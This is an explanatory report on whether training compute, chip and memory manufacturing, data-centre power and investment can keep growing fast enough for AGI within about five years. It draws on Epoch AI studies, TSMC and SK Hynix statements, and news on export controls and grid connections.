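# Compute, data and capital as limits on reaching AGI within five years

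## What has to keep growing for AGI to arrive within five years?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that could do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Some forecasters expect it within about five years, or by the end of 2031. Most of them assume that the chips, electricity, data, researchers and money going into AI will keep growing about as fast as they have lately.

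Today's AI models are neural networks, which are very large collections of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the network a piece of text or an image, compares the network's output with the right answer, and changes the parameters slightly so that the next output is a little closer. It repeats this with trillions of pieces of data. Each arithmetic operation in this process is called a FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about 2e25 FLOP, meaning a 2 followed by 25 zeros.

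Chips have other uses too. Running a finished model for its users is inference, and the many trial runs in which researchers find out what works take up experimental compute. The trials are a large item. Final training runs make up only a minority of what developers spend on research compute, according to a March 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. (Epoch AI is a nonprofit institute that collects data on AI development, and much of what anyone knows about these trends comes from it.)

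Developers pay for ever larger training runs because of scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and compute. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces error by roughly the same amount, according to Benjamin Todd's *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that works on risks from AI. These laws are only regularities in the data, and lower error doesn't translate neatly into a more useful model. But as long as the laws hold, steady progress needs exponential growth in compute.

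Training with more compute also requires more data. In a 2024 study of whether scaling can continue to 2030, Epoch AI used two rules of thumb. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a well-balanced run uses about 20 tokens for each parameter. Together, these rules give a compute of about 120 × parameters², so a run with 100 times the compute trains a model ten times larger on ten times as much data.

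Researchers also keep improving algorithmic efficiency, which means getting the same result from less computation. Todd puts the gain at about tenfold every two years, or roughly 3x a year. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. With physical compute for the largest runs growing about 4x a year, effective compute grows about 4 × 3 = 12x a year. The two factors aren't independent, though, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

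### How much of the growth is money

Training compute can grow because a run uses more chips, because each chip is faster, or because the run goes on for longer. Epoch AI fitted trends to the largest models since 2018 and found that the number of chips grew 1.69x a year, the speed of each chip 1.41x and the length of runs 1.53x:

1.69 × 1.41 × 1.53 ≈ 3.6

Epoch directly measured growth of 4.17x a year. The product of the three separate trends differs from this because Epoch doesn't know all three numbers for every model, so each trend comes from a slightly different set of models. For the models where it knows all three, the product grew 4.27x a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from the direct measurement.

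More chips and longer runs both cost money. Together they make chip-hours grow 1.69 × 1.53 ≈ 2.6x a year, very close to the growth in spending. In Todd's breakdown of the same trend by dollars, spending on training grew 2.5x a year, chips' processing power 1.3x, and their fit to AI work another 1.3x. The last two together raised performance per dollar about 1.7x a year, so total growth was 2.5 × 1.7 ≈ 4.2x. Because the factors multiply, their shares should be compared using logarithms, and by that measure spending accounts for nearly two thirds of the growth (log 2.5 ÷ log 4.2 ≈ 0.64).

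If training runs keep growing 4.2x a year, they will be about 1,300 times larger in five years. If spending stayed flat and only the chips improved, they would be about 14 times larger.

*Slowdown After 2028*, an online analysis based on public chip counts, shows the same thing by comparing two systems. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on roughly 24,000 chips in 2022, and its site in Abilene, Texas, is due to have 400,000 to 500,000 newer ones in 2026. Each new chip is about eight times faster and there are nearly twenty times as many, so raw speed rises about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55x a year, before counting any change in how long training runs last.

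Run length is the factor that will reach its limit soonest. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, since a model that takes a year to train is built on year-old methods by the time it is finished. If its trend continues, frontier runs (those for the most capable models) will reach nine months around 2027, give or take two years. After that, keeping training compute growing at the same pace would require the number of chips to grow by about 2.6x a year instead of 1.7x.

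For a while, the chips for larger training runs could come out of the existing stock. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6x in a year, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which is slower than training runs have grown. But Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that a single frontier run occupied only about 2.5% of installed capacity in 2025, so runs can outgrow the stock by taking a larger share of it. If run length stays fixed, growth of 4.2x a year in training runs against 2.6x in capacity multiplies that share by 1.6 each year. The share would go from 2.5% to 25% in just under five years, and about a quarter is roughly the most that Epoch's 2024 study estimated one company could put into one run. This rough arithmetic suggests that runs could keep outgrowing the stock until around 2030 to 2032.

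### Why the years around 2030 matter

Todd arrives at nearly the same window by a different argument. In his article, first published in March 2025 as *The case for AGI by 2030* and updated in October 2026, he observes that AI has grown largely by taking resources from the rest of the economy. Factories that used to make chips for phones now make them for AI. That can't continue once AI uses most of what is available. AI chips already take up around half of the most advanced manufacturing capacity, and after one more doubling their number can rise only as fast as companies build new factories. Electricity and people are limited in the same way. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 by March 2025, and the world can't supply many more tenfold increases in AI researchers. He thinks a further hundredfold scale-up after 2028 would cost trillions of dollars.

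In Todd's pessimistic case, chip output rises 20% a year from 2029 and each chip improves by 30% a year, so compute grows about 1.5x a year. When effective compute grows 12x a year, it rises 144-fold in two years. At 1.5 × 3 = 4.5x a year, the same gain takes about 3.3 years. His own range for that gain is three to five years, or five to seven if growth in the research workforce also fades.

Progress will slow between 2028 and 2032 unless AI revenue can fund the next round of growth and AI takes over enough of the research. If AI that can contribute to research hasn't arrived by then, the chance of getting it in any given later year drops. Todd "very roughly" puts 40% on AI having transformative effects in the next few years, 30% on a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% on everything else. He adds that these estimates can shift by 25 points depending on the day.

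Suppose nobody knows how much effective compute AGI requires, and each of the next ten tenfold increases is equally likely to be the one that reaches it. If effective compute grows 12x a year, it covers a little more than one of those increases annually, so the chance of AGI is about 11% a year. At 4.5x a year, it covers about two thirds of one, and the chance is 6.5% a year. Slower growth therefore lowers the yearly chance but doesn't bring it close to zero.

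The number of steps could as easily be four or thirty as ten, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on that choice. This is the most serious objection to reading Todd's argument as a case for AGI by 2030, and Epoch AI raises it in *AI in 2030*, even though that report treats scaling as the main driver of progress. Extrapolation can show roughly how well AI will do on tests where it is already improving, but not how much more compute AGI needs or whether it needs new algorithms that might not come by 2030. If the threshold is far off, "AGI by 2030 or slower progress" is still true, but AGI by 2030 is unlikely.

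Todd describes how investment could level off. Companies train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, but most professional work doesn't have such answers. If coding is half of an engineer's job, making it ten times faster less than doubles the engineer's output. AI would remain a very good tool, and investment would level off because revenue did. He counters that models are also improving on messier tasks, though from a lower base, and that researchers have found a new way to improve models every year or two.

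Recent history shows that people are bad at judging how far AI is from a new ability, though it doesn't settle this question. In 2025 Epoch gave proving a substantive new theorem without help as an example of a task on which scaling had brought little improvement. By October 2026, Todd writes, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. Even allowing for claims that mathematicians have yet to check, AI gained this ability sooner than Epoch's example suggested. But results are easier to check in mathematics than in any other subject, so this progress is much weaker evidence about the messy half of the engineer's job.

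### How large a training run is feasible by 2030

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI examined the narrower question of whether training compute could physically keep growing 4x a year until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow (power, chip manufacturing, data, and the delay as signals pass between chips). The smallest of these four estimates is the largest feasible run. Epoch AI used ranges for the uncertain inputs and linked those that tend to move together, since heavy investment in chips would probably come with investment in power stations.

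"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" estimated that a training run of about 2e29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030, some 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, with power and chips as the tightest limits. The existing trend leads to about the same figure, since the largest runs in 2024 used around 5e25 FLOP, and six years of growth at 4x a year gives 5e25 × 4,096 ≈ 2e29. The study therefore found no physical barrier to continuing the trend until 2030, but little room to spare. It left open whether anyone would pay for the necessary cluster of chips, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

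Developers have kept pace so far. The largest training run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5e26 FLOP. Reaching 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030 would take growth of about 3x a year, which is slower than the historical rate.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, took compute growth of 4 to 5x a year as its baseline and examined what continuing that trend would require. The largest models of 2030 would use about 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, on clusters costing around $200 billion, close to 1% of US GDP. Data was less of a concern than in the earlier study, because models can generate much of their own practice material for training in reasoning. The earlier study had mostly set investment aside, but *AI in 2030* explicitly made continued growth in compute conditional on continued growth in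 investment.

Epoch names three credible reasons why growth could depart from the trend. Society could change its mind about AI development, through a turn in investor sentiment or tight regulation. Chips or energy could run short. Or AI could automate much of its own research, and progress might well speed up. The inclusion of investor sentiment alongside physical shortages is notable because nearly two thirds of the growth has come from higher spending.

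Not everyone at the institute expects the trend to last that long. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, argues that investors won't commit a trillion dollars at once. They will fund one step, see what it earns and then decide on the next, and each step takes longer to build than the last. Buying chips takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one or two years, and building a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four or five. The paper's best guess is that every tenfold increase in scale adds a year of waiting. OpenAI's stock of compute, then worth more than $15 billion, would reach a trillion dollars around 2030 if the trend continued, but around 2035 with the longer waits. The later date implies growth of about 1.5x a year.

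This is a gradual slowdown, and companies could keep it from affecting training runs for a year or two by giving those runs a larger share of their chips. Lead times can also shrink quickly, as when xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. The figures so far are ambiguous. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Signs of further slowing weren't statistically significant.

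### The slowdown that CSET expected

People have predicted the end of this growth before. In 2022 *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued that the growth of the previous decade could not last and that a slowdown might already have begun. CSET's reasons were that training was expensive, AI chips were scarce, and very large models congested the connections between processors. It thought it "almost certain" that developers could not overcome all three problems well enough to keep up the pace.

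Training compute has kept growing at roughly the pace CSET cited. CSET noted that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times the compute of a famous model from 2012, which is about 5.3x a year. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a plausible range of 4x to 6x. Growth had once been faster, but Epoch AI finds that it slowed when runs passed about 1e22 FLOP, possibly because they began to need large dedicated clusters, though it isn't confident of that explanation. That slowdown came well before GPT-4, and the further slowdown that CSET expected didn't follow.

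All three obstacles were real. Chips and delays between processors are among the four limits in Epoch's study. But CSET seems to have underestimated how much companies would pay to get past them, which is a reason for caution about today's warnings, since they name many of the same obstacles. One difference is that AI now uses around half of the most advanced chipmaking capacity, so far less is left for it to take over.

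### Current forecasts, and deliberate pauses

Forecasts of AGI differ widely, partly because forecasters define it differently. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects an automated coder around 2027 to 2030 and AI better than human experts at almost all cognitive tasks one to three years later, as 80,000 Hours reported in October 2026. The forecasting site Metaculus asks when a "general AI system" will be able to pass a two-hour conversational test and assemble a model car. Metaculus's forecast moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 in January 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, and was October 2032 in the site's own list of questions in July 2026. The researcher Ege Erdil argued in 2025 that AGI was about 30 years away.

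Laboratories or governments could also delay AGI by stopping on purpose, even without any shortage. Todd gives his odds "absent a major pause" and counts regulation among the biggest reasons progress might be slower. After a pause, training could resume at full size because the chips and power stations would still be there, whereas a collapse in funding would mean that many of them were never built.

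## Can enough AI chips be made?

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, designs them but doesn't manufacture them. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) uses those machines to make processors on discs of silicon called wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that goes beside each processor. TSMC joins processor and memory into a single package, and firms such as Dell and Supermicro build the packages into servers. A shortage at any step limits the output of the whole chain, since processors can't be used without memory, for example.

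### Lithography and wafers

Lithography uses light to print circuits onto silicon. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML makes machines that use it. An analyst on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) noted that ASML had just announced a capacity expansion for 2028, so any extra supply from ASML is about two years away. On the same call, in July, TSMC's finance chief said he saw no bottlenecks in the company's expansion plans. By October, the supply of tools looked tighter. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* says that waiting times for chipmaking equipment, previously three to six months, had reportedly grown to as many as eight, and that TSMC was ordering at existing prices instead of negotiating.

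Eight months is still short compared with the time it takes to build a new factory. On TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said construction takes two to three years. TSMC's 2026 spending will therefore add almost nothing to output that year and a little in 2027, with most of its effect coming in 2028 and 2029. Developing a new manufacturing process and bringing it to full production takes five to seven years. Until 2028, nearly all advanced processors will come from factories that companies had built or started building by 2026.

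TSMC can get somewhat more out of those factories. It is converting equipment from its 5-nanometre process to its 3-nanometre one (the names now label generations rather than physical sizes). Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that the company also expects its capacity for 2-nanometre chips, the newest generation, to more than double in 2027, and its second Arizona factory to start volume production in the third quarter of that year. But Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) reports that 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre chips were both in short supply in September 2026, with Nvidia and Apple taking most of the capacity. When an analyst suggested in July that demand for the most advanced chips was 30% to 50% above supply, TSMC's C.C. Wei wouldn't give a number but called the gap "very big".

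AI has also been taking capacity from phones, as Todd argued. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose from 58% of TSMC's revenue in 2025 to 66% in the second quarter of 2026, while phones fell from 29% to 22%.

TSMC's forecast gives a rough idea of how fast the supply of AI computing power could grow. In January it expected revenue from AI processors to grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year from 2024 to 2029, and in July Wei said growth would be stronger than that. If performance per dollar keeps growing 1.7x a year, as in Todd's breakdown, new computing power would grow about 1.57 × 1.7 ≈ 2.7x a year. That is close to Epoch AI's measurements, in which the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024 and the total stock grew 2.6x in the latest year. But the 1.7 is the weak part of this estimate, because shortages are raising prices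 throughout the supply chain.

### High-bandwidth memory

An AI processor can do arithmetic much faster than ordinary memory can supply it with numbers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces the wait by stacking memory chips and placing the stacks right beside the processor. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has eight stacks around two processors.

SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, expects the memory shortage to last until the end of 2030 (Eastmoney, *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年*, 2026). The company repeated the forecast when it reported results in October, blaming difficult manufacturing processes and how long factories take to build (TechRadar, *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix*, 2026). One of its new plants, which will cost $13 billion, won't start until 2030 (Root.cz, *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*, 2026).

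Memory makers have an interest in predicting strong demand, but their customers are acting as if they believe these predictions. Long-term agreements already cover more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026).

SK Hynix's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 328% higher than a year earlier. A memory maker can't quadruple its output in a year, so most of the increase must have come from higher prices. Inc. Russia reported that the company made an operating profit of $62.1 billion on revenue of $78.1 billion, or about 80 cents on every dollar of sales.

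Higher memory prices reduce how much computing power a given budget buys. For illustration, if memory makes up a fifth of a server's cost and its price triples, the server costs 0.8 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 times as much, and the same money buys about 29% fewer servers. Buyers of phones and computers are worse off, because data-centre companies can outbid them. SK Hynix has told investors that it will probably ship less memory for those products, according to ServerNews' *SK Hynix*.

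### Packaging and servers

TSMC's main packaging method for AI chips is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". TSMC sets the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon filled with fine wiring, then mounts the assembly on a base. On TSMC's July earnings call, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said packaging capacity was so short that it was limiting his customers' growth. He welcomed a competing method from Intel, because every chip Intel packages lets TSMC sell another processor.

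Packaging capacity is growing quickly, though. Tom's Hardware cites industry estimates of about 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, apparently for CoWoS, and a target of 227,000 in 2027, which would be 2.1 times as many. To keep computing power growing at 2.6x a year, each packaged wafer would have to carry about 1.2 times as much computing power as the year before, which is plausible if new chips keep improving. GlobalFoundries has also agreed to make the wiring layers for TSMC in the United States, but won't reach large volumes until the first half of 2028.

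Testing the finished packages has become another bottleneck. A Blackwell chip reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as a chip from the generation before it, and its successor, Rubin, could take up to seven times as long. So a factory with the same number of testing machines finishes fewer chips, and Wei confirmed in July that these machines were in short supply.

Companies can expand server assembly faster than the earlier steps because it doesn't need lithography machines or cleanrooms. Parts shortages cause most of the delays. Some of the scarce parts are simple, such as the chips that manage a server's power supply, which manufacturers make with decades-old processes.

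### How many chips a training run needs

People usually measure AI computing power in H100s, after an Nvidia chip released in 2022. One H100 performs about 1e15 operations a second. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data, so assume that it does useful work 40% of the time. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip delivers:

1e15 × 0.4 × 8.64e6 ≈ 3.5e21 FLOP

The run of 2e29 FLOP that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 would need about 58 million such chips. If the run lasted nine months, it would need only 21 million. Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 makes them less precise but doubles an H100's speed, which would reduce the nine-month total to about 11 million.

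Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that by 2030 manufacturers could supply enough chips for a single training run to use the equivalent of 100 million H100s, after setting aside chips for competing companies and for serving users. That would allow a run of 9e29 FLOP. The estimate ranged from 20 million to 400 million H100 equivalents, which would allow 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP. A run of 2e29 FLOP is near the low end. The study named packaging and HBM as the main limits on chip production, and both are still in short supply two years later.

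Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 allow a rough estimate of how many AI chips exist now. By the arithmetic above, its training run of 5e26 FLOP would have kept about 145,000 H100s busy for 100 days. If that was 2.5% of the world's capacity in 2025, the total was about 6 million H100-equivalents, where a newer chip counts as several. A year and a half of growth at 2.6x a year would bring the total to about 24 million at the end of 2026, with 15 million of those added during 2026. Either figure could be wrong by a factor of two.

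Fifty-eight million chips is more than twice the world's present stock and about four years of output at the 2026 rate, and roughly four years are available. If output stayed at that rate, the stock would reach 24 + 4 × 15 = 84 million by the end of 2030, ignoring chips that wear out. A company that could use a quarter of them would have 21 million, just enough to finish the run in nine months, by autumn 2031. If output grew 1.5x a year instead, the stock would be about 200 million and the same company could finish in about four months.

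Chip production alone probably won't prevent a training run of 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2031. But if chip output stayed flat, the total stock would be growing only about 20% a year by 2030, so later runs couldn't keep growing at close to the old rate. A company that put a quarter of the world's chips into one run for nine months also couldn't use them to serve customers or test new ideas, and the shortage is likely to limit those uses first.

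The 2024 study projected that electricity would run short before chips. In January 2026, Wei said that chips had run short first, and that cloud companies had told him TSMC's wafers were the bottleneck. Those companies were asking him for more wafers at the time, so they had a reason to say this.

### Why chipmakers build less than their customers ask for

Wei said in July that, to decide what TSMC should build, he asks chip designers and the cloud companies that buy from them how much they will need. He believes each of them is honest, but "all the truth together is not a truth". If four cloud companies each plan to win 40% of the market, their orders add up to 160% of it.

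He said in January that he was "very nervous" about whether the demand was real, and that investing carelessly would be "a big disaster". So he asked the cloud companies for evidence that AI was making them money. TSMC also checks progress on the buildings and racks for new data centres, to make sure its chips won't end up in storage.

His caution makes sense for a business that pays most of its costs in advance. A chip factory costs nearly as much to run half empty as full, and it opens two or three years after the decision to build it, when demand may have changed. If TSMC builds too little, it loses some sales but keeps its factories full, whereas building too much leaves some of them idle. Customers can't easily switch if it expands slowly, because moving a design to another manufacturer and reaching volume production takes about five years.

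The spending figures fit this account. TSMC spent $40.9 billion on factories and equipment in 2025, about 34% of its revenue. In October 2026 it raised its forecast for the year's sales growth to 44% but left its spending plan at $60 billion to $64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). That is about 35% of expected revenue, so its investment is growing roughly in line with its sales. SK Hynix looks more cautious. It will spend at least $30 billion on capacity in 2026, less than half of its operating profit from a single quarter, up from about $23 billion in 2025. It also plans to return $75 billion to shareholders, though much of that comes from a one-off gain on an investment.

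TSMC raised its 2026 budget from an initial $52 billion to $56 billion, and in July it promised another $100 billion for Arizona. But Wei said part of the budget increase only covers higher equipment prices, and he gave no fixed timetable for the Arizona spending because its pace depends on the market.

This caution limits the boom, because even unlimited funding couldn't buy many more chips before 2028. It also limits a later glut. If demand really is 30% to 50% above supply, customers could cut their orders by 23% to 33% before any factory stood idle. A moderate fall in AI investment might therefore make chips cheaper without reducing the number made. The actual margin is probably smaller, since customers who ordered extra to protect their place in the queue would cancel first. A glut could also be worse because factories begun in 2026 will open in 2028 and 2029 even if demand has fallen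 by then, and Wei said he wasn't sure whether demand would dip before 2030.

### Taiwan and export controls

A war, a blockade or a major earthquake could cut off chip supplies much faster than any change in the market. TSMC had nearly 20 factories and packaging plants in development in October 2026, 13 of them in Taiwan, according to Observer. Once its Arizona site is complete, about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips will be there, and most of the rest will remain in Taiwan. Arizona couldn't soon replace the whole supply chain, because in January TSMC was still applying for permits for its first advanced packaging plant there.

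Existing data centres elsewhere would keep running. If all production stopped at the end of 2026, a company able to use a quarter of the estimated 24 million H100-equivalents could still do a training run of about 6e28 FLOP in nine months, over a hundred times larger than Grok 4's. It would have to link chips across many sites, and competitors would want the same chips. Physical compute would not grow again until someone rebuilt the factories, which would take years.

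Export controls can also cut off supply suddenly, but mainly for particular buyers. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China for years, and Chinese companies have responded by renting chips in other countries. Data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere provided about 24% of China's AI computing capacity, according to research cited in Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026).

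The US Commerce Department moved to stop this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, as Faisal reported in *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments to Four Southeast Asian Countries* (2026). Cloud companies have 90 days to get a licence by proving that their users don't include restricted firms. An executive at one of them complained that nobody knew how to apply.

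A week later, news outlets reported that Nvidia had told Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries on that list. The main account is a Financial Times story, republished in CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, which relies on three unnamed people who said it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Indian Defense News describes it as temporary and mentions a mechanism for releasing the delayed servers, but gives no date. The report is credible but unconfirmed, as Nvidia declined to comment.

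The halt doesn't reduce the number of chips in the world. As long as chips are scarce, Nvidia can probably sell the undelivered servers to other buyers, most likely American companies. Chinese developers lose the most, since they still depend heavily on Nvidia's chips for the early stages of training. The halt also affects some American plans. Firmus Grid, a company that rents out AI chips, had announced two Malaysian data centres to support OpenAI and a deal to rent computing power across the region to Meta.

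## Can enough electricity and building sites be found?

An AI chip needs a building that can power and cool it. An H100 draws 700 watts alone and up to 1,700 watts counting its share of the servers, network and cooling, so a million H100s need up to 1.7 gigawatts (GW). One GW is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor.

### How much power a training run needs

To estimate the power for a run of 2e29 FLOP, Epoch AI's 2024 study started from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had trained on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts each, those chips needed 27 megawatts (MW), or 0.027 GW. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by then, 8-bit numbers to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long:

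27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5,600 MW, or about 6 GW

Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) later forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. At the time, the largest runs drew a little over 100 MW, and that figure had been growing 2.2x a year. They allow for growth of up to 2.9x a year, because companies that can't make their runs any longer would need more chips at once. Power would grow more slowly if companies settled for smaller runs instead.

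The largest AI data centre operating in November 2026 is in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon runs chips for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the site's computing equipment can draw 1,037 MW, compared with 946 MW at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis and 824 MW at OpenAI's Abilene site. Cooling and other overheads add about a fifth, so New Carlisle needs roughly 1.2 GW.

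The largest site's power capacity would have to grow about 1.3x a year to host a 4 GW run by the end of 2030, or 1.9x a year to host a 16 GW run. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3x a year. Chips are becoming about 1.4x more efficient each year, so power capacity has grown around 2.3x a year, faster than either run would require.

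The 2024 study expected single campuses to reach 1 to 5 GW by 2030, enough for runs of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP. Some developers now want more. SpaceX has asked for up to 6 GW in Cochise County, Arizona, according to *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) on the trade site Voltgrid News, and a project in Utah could eventually use 9 GW. Both are only proposals. Among the sites that Epoch AI tracks, the largest in 2030 will be OpenAI's in Santa Teresa, New Mexico, with the equivalent of 5.1 million H100s, according to Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*. A run of 2e29 FLOP needs about 11 million H100s for nine months at 8-bit precision, so this site could do a little under half of such a run in that time.

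The study estimated that one company could obtain about 8 GW by linking several sites, with a range of 2 to 45 GW. It assumed that US data centres of all kinds would reach 90 GW by 2030, that about 30 GW of this would be for AI, and that one company could use 26% of the AI capacity for a single training run.

The 90 GW now looks far too low. *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026), by the research firm Rystad Energy, forecasts that the United States will add 121 GW of data centres between 2027 and 2030 alone. If half of that serves AI, 26% of the AI share is about 16 GW, the top of the range that Epoch AI and EPRI forecast for one training run. So the country will probably have enough power for the largest run if these data centres open roughly on time. Developers have announced 300 GW for the same years, so Rystad's forecast already includes a heavy discount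 for projects that fail.

### What holds up the power

A developer usually first asks the local utility for a connection. The grid operator then studies whether its lines and power stations can handle the extra load, and if they can't, the developer has to wait for upgrades. Many developers apply in several places and build in only one. In Texas, requests to the grid operator, ERCOT, total 474 GW, more than five times the state's record demand. In September, ERCOT conditionally put 66.4 GW of these requests in its top tier and excluded 302.2 GW from its first group study, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. A Texas law now requires applicants to pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, disclose duplicate requests and prove that they control a site.

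The site also needs transformers, which convert the grid's high voltage to the lower voltages its equipment can use. The research firm Sightline Climate found that transformers, gas turbines and specialised workers are all scarce. Parkiet's *Amerykanie mówią 'dość'* reports that the firm counted 12 GW of data centres due to open in 2026, with construction under way on only a third of them. One late part can stop a whole project, because the chips can't run without a transformer.

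New gas power stations also face a long wait for turbines. GE Vernova, a leading turbine maker, had a backlog of 83 GW in January 2026, and Mitsubishi had already sold most of its 2027 and 2028 production, according to Beecher Local's *Surge in gas-fired power for data centers, with Texas leading* (2026). Both are expanding their American factories, but a new customer for a large turbine could still wait until 2029.

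Developers also need permits, typically for land use, rainwater runoff and, if they generate power on site, air pollution. Larger projects tend to be further behind. In early 2026, 53% of planned US projects had got through permitting, but they made up only 32% of planned capacity, according to Wood Mackenzie figures from the American Public Power Association (2026). That matters for training, which benefits most from very large sites.

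Rystad expects slow construction to push nearly a third of the capacity it forecasts for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year.

### Ways round the grid

The fastest way to avoid the queue for a grid connection is to burn gas on site. SpaceX, which took over xAI's data centres, started Colossus 2 in January 2026, but the Tennessee Valley Authority connected it to the grid only around the start of December (Skidmore, 2026, *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*). Gas turbines powered it for most of a year. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, had spoken of opening with a full gigawatt, but satellite images showed enough cooling equipment for only 350 MW, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026).

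The turbines also led to lawsuits. The civil rights organisation NAACP accuses SpaceX of building and running the power plant without the required permits. Mississippi regulators later approved 41 turbines with a combined capacity of 1.2 GW and upheld that permit in November, but campaigners are still challenging it in federal court.

Other developers have similar plans. A third of planned US data centres will generate their own power, mostly from gas, according to research in E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that a larger and more permanent supply from new gas or solar power would take three to five years from the decision to build.

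Batteries can make a grid connection possible sooner, although they don't generate electricity. A utility has to plan for the few hours when demand peaks, and a data centre that runs on batteries during those hours adds less to the peak. The Tennessee Valley Authority mentioned large on-site batteries when it connected Colossus 2.

A data centre can also reduce its demand by pausing work. Texas now requires new large electricity users to accept being cut off in an emergency. Training can tolerate this fairly well because the computers can save their progress and resume later, but serving customers is harder to interrupt. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Colossus 2 will cost about $58 billion once it has 1.5 GW of computing equipment. If the whole site lasts five years, each idle hour wastes about $1.3 million, and fifty idle hours a year waste 0.6% of its working time.

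Building abroad is becoming harder. Kiplinger lists a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, as the fifth largest in the world by computing power, but the new American export rule and Nvidia's reported halt on shipments both cover Malaysia. There are also fewer projects outside America, with North America accounting for 80% of the power in large projects proposed in 2025, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026).

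### Can companies pay their way past a shortage?

An AI data centre spends far more on chips than on electricity, so its owner can afford to pay well above the usual price for power. Colossus 2 shows how large the difference is. With cooling, the finished site would use about 1.8 GW. At an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour, running it constantly for a year would cost:

1,840 MW × 8,760 hours × $60 ≈ $1 billion

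The $58 billion for the site comes to $11.6 billion a year over five years. Electricity is therefore about 8% of the total annual cost, and doubling its price would raise that total by about 8%.

Grid connection costs also look small. SpaceX cites $3.6 billion of grid upgrades for its Arizona campus, or $0.6 million per MW, whereas Colossus 2 costs about $38 million per MW of computing equipment. Virginia will soon ask large users for collateral of up to $1.5 million per MW and a 14-year commitment. Those terms will deter speculators, but a company sure of its plans can meet them.

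Building new power stations costs much more than buying electricity. Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that by 2030 the infrastructure to power a large training run would cost around 40% as much as its chips. A company that had to pay for all of it could buy about 29% fewer chips on the same budget. That loss is substantial, but it equals only a few months of growth at recent rates.

Colossus 2 partly supports this argument. SpaceX paid for turbines and opened it long before the grid was ready, though well below full power. Mississippi's regulator sought about $6.1 million in fines, roughly 0.01 per cent of Colossus 2's expected cost, over construction at three of the company's sites.

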